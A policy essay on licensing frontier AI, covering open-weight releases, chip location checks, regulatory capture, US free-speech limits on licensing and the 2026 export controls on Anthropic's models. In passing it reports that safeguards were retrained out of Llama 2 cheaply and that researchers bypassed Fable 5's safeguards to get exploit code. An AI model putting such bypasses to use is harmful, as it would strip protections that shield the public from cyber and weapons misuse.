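None of these triggers helps much once a developer has published a model's parameters, also called its weights. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

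A law could require Amazon to build safeguards into Ergo, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them, sometimes cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons before training small models. The models still did poorly on questions about the subject after substantial retraining on such text. But they could use the information when someone included it in a request, so filtering protects better against a novice with no documents than against one who has found them.

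Revoking a licence would achieve even less. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An authority could order Mistral to stop distributing Large 4 and tell cloud companies not to run it, but it could not find every copy. Running the model takes about eight top-end chips, which a determined group could rent or buy.

A regulator can fully enforce a refusal to license an open-weight model only before the model is released. An examiner would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them. A national rule would also not cover foreign developers. An American ban on releasing powerful open models would have applied to Amazon but not to the Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones.

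Those models are some months behind the best closed models. User vetting at Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore give defenders only about that much time before others can get a similar capability without vetting.

### Putting the control in the chip

Chips are the part of AI most like a reactor, because a government can count them, few companies make them, and they can't be downloaded. Since October 2022 the United States has required export licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China, but smugglers have evaded this requirement. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

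A location check could reveal some of this smuggling:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering, and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server.

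The location check does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without moving them from the building where their owner said they were.

In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers went further, proposing chips that would need a digital operating licence, which an authority would renew periodically. This would solve the problem of revocation for hardware, because a chip would automatically stop working properly if its licence wasn't renewed.

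Nvidia attacked remote shut-off controls in August 2025 and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. A hacker who took control of such a system could switch off a hospital's computers. This is a strong argument against remote shut-off but a weak one against location checks, which only report where a chip is. Later that year Nvidia itself developed optional software that could estimate a chip's location. But the commercial objection to Clipper applies to both measures. Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors", and foreign buyers may prefer chips that the US government cannot track or switch off.

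Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department six months to require location checks on export-controlled chips, and would make exporters report chips that had been moved or tampered with. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to cover access to rented chips through the cloud. The House passed it in January 2026. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

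### Can Britain regulate models made elsewhere?

Most countries neither design advanced chips nor host the leading AI companies, so they have to regulate models developed abroad. In October 2026 the British government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, make developers run tests, and penalise those that refused. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. This could apply even to an open-weight model.

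Smith objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose quick access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The difference is consistent with heavier regulation reducing access, but the figures alone do not show which rules were responsible.

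The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a similar argument against a new AI law on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. He opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials fear a new regulator could end the UK AI Security Institute's early access to American models. That would be a serious loss, because the institute's tests have produced some of the best public evidence about what these models can do.

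Reynolds also warned against proposing rules when there is no one to regulate, but Britain has Google DeepMind, though its parent company is American. His fear about access is most plausible for a law that imposes heavy costs or long delays. A duty to allow tests that companies already accept voluntarily would cost them much less, and they would have to weigh that cost against losing British customers.

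Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Such terms would give Britain some control over a company that sells access to a model running on its own computers, because the company could lose its British customers, but very little control over an open-weight model that people can download free from a foreign website.

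## Do licences protect the public or the licensed firms?

An official who can refuse a licence to a dangerous company can also refuse one to a safe company, and companies that already have licences may welcome the reduced competition. Critics of AI licensing think some AI companies are hoping for this. Economists have studied the problem for more than fifty years, mostly in industries much less dangerous than AI.

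### Why would a firm ask for regulation?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves that industry. He thought any industry with enough political power would use the state to limit entry by new rivals. Customers rarely stop it, because each loses so little. Suppose a rule adds $1 a year to the bills of 50 million customers, and ten firms share the money equally. Each firm gains $5 million a year and might well hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer would hire one to save $1.

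Airlines were one of Stigler's examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American routes and fares from 1938, and The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) points out that in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and granted none. Congress began to dismantle these controls in 1978 without ending the FAA's safety licensing of aircraft, pilots and airlines. Fares fell, and flying kept getting safer because that licensing continued.

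Firms can also want regulation because the public has stopped trusting them, even as they work to weaken it. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted Americans with its account of the Chicago meatpacking plants, and meat sales dropped. The big packers accepted federal inspection, which could reassure customers at home and in Europe. But they successfully lobbied to make taxpayers pay for the inspections and to remove a requirement to put dates on cans.

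A third motive is fear of a reckless competitor. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, because a second accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

What firms say about their motives doesn't help much, but the results of a rule can.

| Evidence | If firms mainly want to keep rivals out | If firms mainly want trust, or restraint on reckless rivals |
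|---|---|---|
| Sales | Fall, because customers pay more for nothing extra | Hold up, because customers value the assurance |
| Small, safe firms | Face much the same costs as large ones | Get exemptions or lighter duties |
| Stricter versions of the rule | Firms support them only if rivals suffer more | Firms support them even if they bear most of the cost |
| Accidents | Stay as common as before | Become rarer |

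### What licences did to wages and prices

The largest body of evidence concerns occupations. In the early 1950s about 5% of American workers needed a state licence to do their jobs. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in a 2008 survey, published in 2013, that 29% needed a licence from some level of government. Official labour statistics, which are based on different survey questions, put the figure at a little over a fifth. Kleiner and Krueger also found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Government certification, which doesn't stop uncertified people from working, was associated with a much smaller pay gain. This suggests that part of the 18% comes from keeping competitors out.

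Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. They then used these numbers to work out how much customers benefited. If a licence makes a service better, customers should be willing to pay more for it, which limits the fall in employment. By this reasoning, better service made up for about 80% of the increase in prices. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12% of the occupation's total value to workers and customers.

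Workers bore 70% of that loss, because their higher wages covered only about 60% of the cost of the training a licence required. This only partly fits Stigler's theory. The clearest winners are people already in the job when the law passed, since states often excuse them from the new training.

Other research has found less evidence that licensing improves quality. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing came with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) studied a website where people hire tradesmen for home repairs. Customers considered prices and reviews but hardly considered licences. Stricter state licensing rules meant less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

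Licensing boards can also serve the trade they regulate, as Stigler expected. In North Carolina, a dental board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered beauticians and mall kiosks to stop whitening teeth, after dentists complained mainly about the low prices these competitors charged. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that such a board can be sued under competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

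### Hairdressers and catastrophes

The case for a licence is stronger where customers can't judge quality and mistakes kill than it is for haircuts, which customers can judge for themselves and which grow out. D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%.

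Even midwives mostly endanger their own clients, whereas an AI model could harm millions of people who never used it. Kleiner and Soltas's method would not count any of that harm, because it measures a licence's value by what customers will pay. A company's customers may pay nothing extra for a model that is less likely to help someone else start an epidemic.

Studies of occupations also measure typical results, while an AI licence would be meant to prevent very rare disasters. Suppose licensing frontier developers costs society $2 billion a year, and one such disaster would cost $1 trillion. Licensing pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of that disaster by 0.2 percentage points, for instance from 0.5% to 0.3%. Nobody could detect this reduction in the accident record, because at those rates a disaster would happen on average once every 200 years without licensing and once every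 333 years with it.

The disappointing results of licensing hairdressers don't show that licensing AI developers would fail. But if AI disasters are rare anyway, a useless agency could take credit for every year without one, and people might not notice for decades that it was useless.

### How much did licensing add to the cost of a reactor?

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, and critics of licensing often blame the regulator for how much it costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the "overnight" construction costs, which exclude interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun in 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in the early 1970s cost about $1,800 to $2,500. Most of the American reactors still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost $3,000 to $6,000.

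The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that ever-stricter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, not counting inflation. By his account, new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of the same output by 41% and the concrete by 27%. Changes during construction were especially expensive, because crews had to tear out finished work while the company paid interest on its loans.

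Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attribute less of the rise in reactor costs to regulation. They found that "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But the cause of soft costs is hard to determine, because a site may need a supervisor either because it is badly run or because the regulator wants every weld documented.

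South Korea licenses reactors too, yet Lovering and colleagues found that its construction costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. One state-controlled utility built similar designs repeatedly, often in pairs. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures, and that the figures left out interest, which hides the cost of delay. From 2012, Korean investigators found forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and prosecutors charged about 100 people.

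Licensing clearly added a lot to the cost of American reactors, but studies disagree about what share of the cost it caused. Korea's experience suggests that unstable designs and changing rules did more to raise costs than the licence requirement itself. The expense also did little for the licensed firms, since American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors they had ordered. High compliance costs are therefore poor evidence of regulatory capture, unless somebody in the industry profits from them.

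### Sacks against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks Anthropic would profit from licensing. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August he called the company's plans "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval that would handicap the United States against China. Delay is a real drawback, but an honest agency could cause it too.

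In his November essay, Amodei asked for compulsory testing and a government power to block models. Sacks replied with a more specific argument about capture: "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He also said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost every company $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report Kahn cites. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 10%, a share about 130 times as large.

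Anthropic's June framework would cost most small companies nothing, because it exempts developers that fall below both its spending threshold and its revenue threshold of $500 million a year. At present the framework would probably cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED said a handful might, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars.

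Sacks also objects to the framework's threshold of 10^25 training operations. He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argues that such a low threshold would burden developers of less capable systems. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times Anthropic's. A higher threshold exempts more small developers, but it also misses a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient.

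In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But he expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. That could happen if many more companies earn $500 million from AI, although Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the insults suggest, and is mostly about which companies the bill should cover and who may change the criteria.

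Exempting small firms to avoid regulatory capture also exempts any that are dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

### The opposite accusation

Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would override some state laws. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts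 halt AI models* (2026) reports that a court order could halt a model for 45 days.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defence, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic later said it would revise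 the draft.

This looks more like the case of the meatpackers than that of the airlines. The June framework suggested paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random, and it opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal regime. The leaked draft was weaker on the points that would have burdened Anthropic most. Amodei's November essay was stricter again, and would leave states free to go further than federal law in most areas.

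Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting a leading company design the rules. He argues that Anthropic's proposals consistently favour Anthropic, for example by requiring the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that it already carries out. He especially doubts evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of these jobs, and that an evaluator paid as well as the staff would probably depend on Anthropic's own backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

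State legislation partly supports Karpf. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strongest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did passed. Such laws can still bind a company that would otherwise cut corners, but they demand little of the companies that helped to shape them. OpenAI's June proposal shows a similar bias. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique found that it explained how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how anyone would test a model.

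### Does self-interest discredit the plan?

Amodei told his critics that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. One example is the 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may improve the next one. If it binds only the frontier companies, everyone behind them gets time to catch up, which is the opposite of what Stigler would expect. But the same delay for all of the frontier companies tends to preserve their current ranking, and Karpf says Anthropic is winning. Thompson (2026) sensibly notes in *Frontier Overhangs* that slowing down may be both sincere and strategically useful to the leading labs.

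Amodei has also described the public's hostility to AI as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", so AI companies probably share the meatpackers' motive of winning public trust.

Many supporters of regulation have no AI company to protect. Karpf wants government enforcement with serious penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call for a new expert agency. Their support doesn't prove that licences would work, but it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. Opponents have interests too, since venture capitalists who fund start-ups gain from lighter rules.

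The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, prefers compulsory disclosure to vetting models before release. Disclosure offers some protection against capture, because incumbents have less to gain by capturing an agency that only collects reports. Such an agency can't refuse a newcomer, but it also can't stop a reckless incumbent.

Overall, the evidence that Anthropic is trying to shut out small rivals is weak, because its thresholds exempt nearly all of them. The evidence that companies soften the rules that bind them is much better. A legislature worried about capture should therefore pay most attention to who checks the licensed firms, and could borrow several protections from the cases above:

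- Give the agency power over safety only, with no say over prices or over how many companies the market needs.
- Increase duties gradually with a company's size, so that a firm reaching $500 million in revenue doesn't suddenly face the same costs as one earning $65 billion.
- Publish the criteria for refusal, apply them equally to every developer, and let a company that is turned down appeal to a court.
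- Keep employees of licensed firms off the board.
- Pay evaluators from a levy on the whole industry and assign them at random.
- Leave states free to pass stricter laws and victims free to sue, so that a company can't escape every check by winning over one agency.
- Publish every application, refusal and delay, so that outsiders can see whether newcomers are getting in.

Anthropic's framework also suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator may take a job at an AI company. This would slow the revolving door that worries Karpf, but it would make recruitment harder in a field where few people have the necessary skills. An agency that imposed it would probably have to pay far above the normal government scale.

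## Who should hold the power to refuse? Legal limits and the US controls of 2026

Officials can abuse the power to refuse a licence even if no company has captured their agency. They might favour friends, punish critics or never answer an application. American courts have spent decades deciding how much discretion licensing officials may have, mostly in cases about guns and speech. Since June 2026 the federal government has controlled the release of some AI models with few of the limits those courts required.

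### New York's gun permits

Until 2022, New York gave an unrestricted permit to carry a concealed handgun only to people who showed "proper cause", meaning a greater need for self-protection than the general public had. Robert Nash had a permit limited to hunting and target shooting. He asked officials to remove the limits, citing a string of robberies in his neighbourhood and a gun safety course he had taken, but they refused.

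In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down the proper-cause rule by six votes to three. It held that ordinary citizens have a constitutional right to carry a handgun in public for self-defence, and that a state can't make them prove a special need first. Five other states and the District of Columbia had similar may-issue rules. The Court did not question the shall-issue permits that most states used, under which anyone who passes the required checks gets a permit. But it warned that long waits or very high fees could make those permits unconstitutional.

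May-issue permits have a history of favouritism. In 2022 a jury in Santa Clara County, California, found Sheriff Laurie Smith guilty of misconduct that included favouring donors and other well-connected people when issuing permits. But discretion can also be useful, because an official may see a danger that the written criteria missed. After *Bruen*, New York required applicants to show "good moral character", and a federal appeals court allowed it to keep that rule.

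*Bruen* was about carrying guns in public, so it did not settle the legality of purchase permits like those studied in Connecticut and Missouri for their effect on homicide. No one has a comparable constitutional right to an AI model. But the Court took its description of acceptable permit criteria, "narrow, objective, and definite", from a 1969 case about permits for protest marches. The free-speech rules from that case might also apply to a licence for AI.

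### When a licence restricts speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from saying something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

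Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes than of outright bans on publication. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that a licence that restricts speech normally needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Daniel Bernstein used these rules to challenge the export controls on encryption. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal district court ruled that his code was speech, and in 1999 a three-judge appeals panel held, two to one, that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. They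 were supposed to decide within 90 days, but they could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants had no meaningful way to appeal to a court.

The panel's ruling protected source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, which means it binds no court. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

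Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train an AI model are probably protected speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Text that a person produces with a model is probably also protected, as that person's own speech. But they think a model's weights are probably not protected, since nobody communicates by reading trillions of numbers, so a regulator that blocked a model's release could argue that it was restricting a machine rather than a speaker. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, however, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that models have strong protection and to include the four safeguards from the start.

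Courts also apply a stricter test to rules that target particular subjects or opinions. A required filter against instructions for biological weapons targets a subject, so it might face that test. It could well pass, because preventing mass killing is about as strong a reason as a government can have. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. A rule that models must avoid certain political opinions would be much harder to defend.

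Scher works at MIRI, which wants an international halt to work that leads towards superintelligence, so the two are not neutral about whether a licence would be lawful. But the obstacle they identify is serious. Courts have become less willing to let agencies extend old statutes to new problems, so a lasting licensing scheme would need a new law from Congress.

### Taking a licence away

The Constitution also limits how a government may withdraw permission it has already given. Georgia used to suspend the licence of any uninsured driver who had a crash, whoever was at fault, unless the driver put up money to cover possible claims. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Mark and Scher expect that an AI company too could often demand a hearing before losing its licence. In an emergency the government may act first and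 hold the hearing afterwards, as when health officials seize spoiled food.

Lawmakers can reduce these disputes by specifying what licence holders are entitled to expect. A company whose licence expires unless renewed has a weaker claim to keep it forever. The government must still treat similar companies alike. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue a village that demanded a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. Mark and Scher think an AI company would rarely win a case like this if the regulator had documented its reasons for treating the company differently.

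### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the process to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could work with the government to choose those partners.

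According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer limits what officials may do under that section, but not the powers they already have under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court, so if officials pressed a company to join the voluntary framework, the company could not sue them for breaking the order.

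### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In a letter the company received three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

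The order formally required an export licence, but its effect was to remove two products from the whole market, including for American customers it did not cover.

The letter gave no reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software weaknesses and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

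The administration described the problem as much more serious. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's slow response and said the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the government's first call had given no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

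Outsiders cannot settle this argument, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Anthropic gave a more detailed account of the technical dispute, and other researchers could check parts of it by giving the same task to the other models. But Anthropic chose which tests to report and had a strong interest in making the problem look small.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one to bar a product from every foreigner. Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018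 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on notice and judicial review, though Anthropic could still have made a constitutional claim.

The company might have had a reasonable free-speech claim. The letter applied "until further notice" and contained no criteria for refusing a licence and no explanation of why other companies' models were exempt. The judges found much the same defects in Bernstein's case. But the company would have had to persuade a court that access to an AI model is protected speech, and a lawsuit could have lasted much longer than the controls did.

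Anthropic negotiated instead. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility from the government could have disrupted the sale. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

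By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company says that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The controls therefore changed the product, but if both versions were that strong, it is hard to see why the original justified a recall.

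The US attached conditions when it lifted the restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European legislators called this power over foreign customers a "kill switch" and used it to argue that Europe needs its own AI.

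### OpenAI waits for a green light

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to limit a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI announced a limited preview at the government's request and said it had told officials who was taking part.

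OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including network defenders. It presented the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman spent the next two weeks in what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

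A 13-day wait is short compared with approval times for aircraft or drugs. But nobody outside the talks knew how long it would last or what OpenAI had to do to end it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the government and the companies as negotiating access case by case.

Written rules could have solved this problem. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish the text. A separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord, followed on 29 September. Two weeks later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the August framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests depend on early access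 to American models.

### Is this a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the argument rests mainly on the order of events. The administration promised not to create a licence, then imposed one on Anthropic ten days later. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted a request it plainly disliked. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding this power alone and using it in secret.

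The administration can reasonably reply that its order disclaims any licence, that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and that the export controls responded to a specific security report about one company. Multiple sources told FOX Business that officials had warned Anthropic before the launch that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the policy as a way to strengthen cyber defence while keeping the American lead in AI.

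De facto licensing is still the better description. According to Bove, Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company then received a binding order. Any developer that now gets a similar request has to assume that refusing could lead to a binding order too. OpenAI waited for permission before its full release, and Anthropic got its models back on conditions that the government can enforce by reimposing the controls. Permission in advance, continuing conditions and the threat of withdrawal are the main features of a licence, although there is no law setting out how to get one, as there normally would be.

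In American gun law terms, it is an extreme form of may-issue licence. New York's officials at least had to apply a test that courts had interpreted in public. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the secrecy would make such favouritism very hard to detect.

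The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so people had some reason to suspect that the June controls were retaliation. Several facts suggest otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The government also restricted OpenAI's model, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. The government could have answered the suspicion directly by publishing its reasons.

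### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated 22 July, would replace much of this with written rules. It divides developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also follow the rules for the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
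| Large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years | Register; publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier |

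Under the bill, large developers could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current entry in the registry. The entry only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Registration differs from a licence because officials could not turn down a company that supplies this information and pays the fee. A company that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a business that has spent $1 billion on AI.

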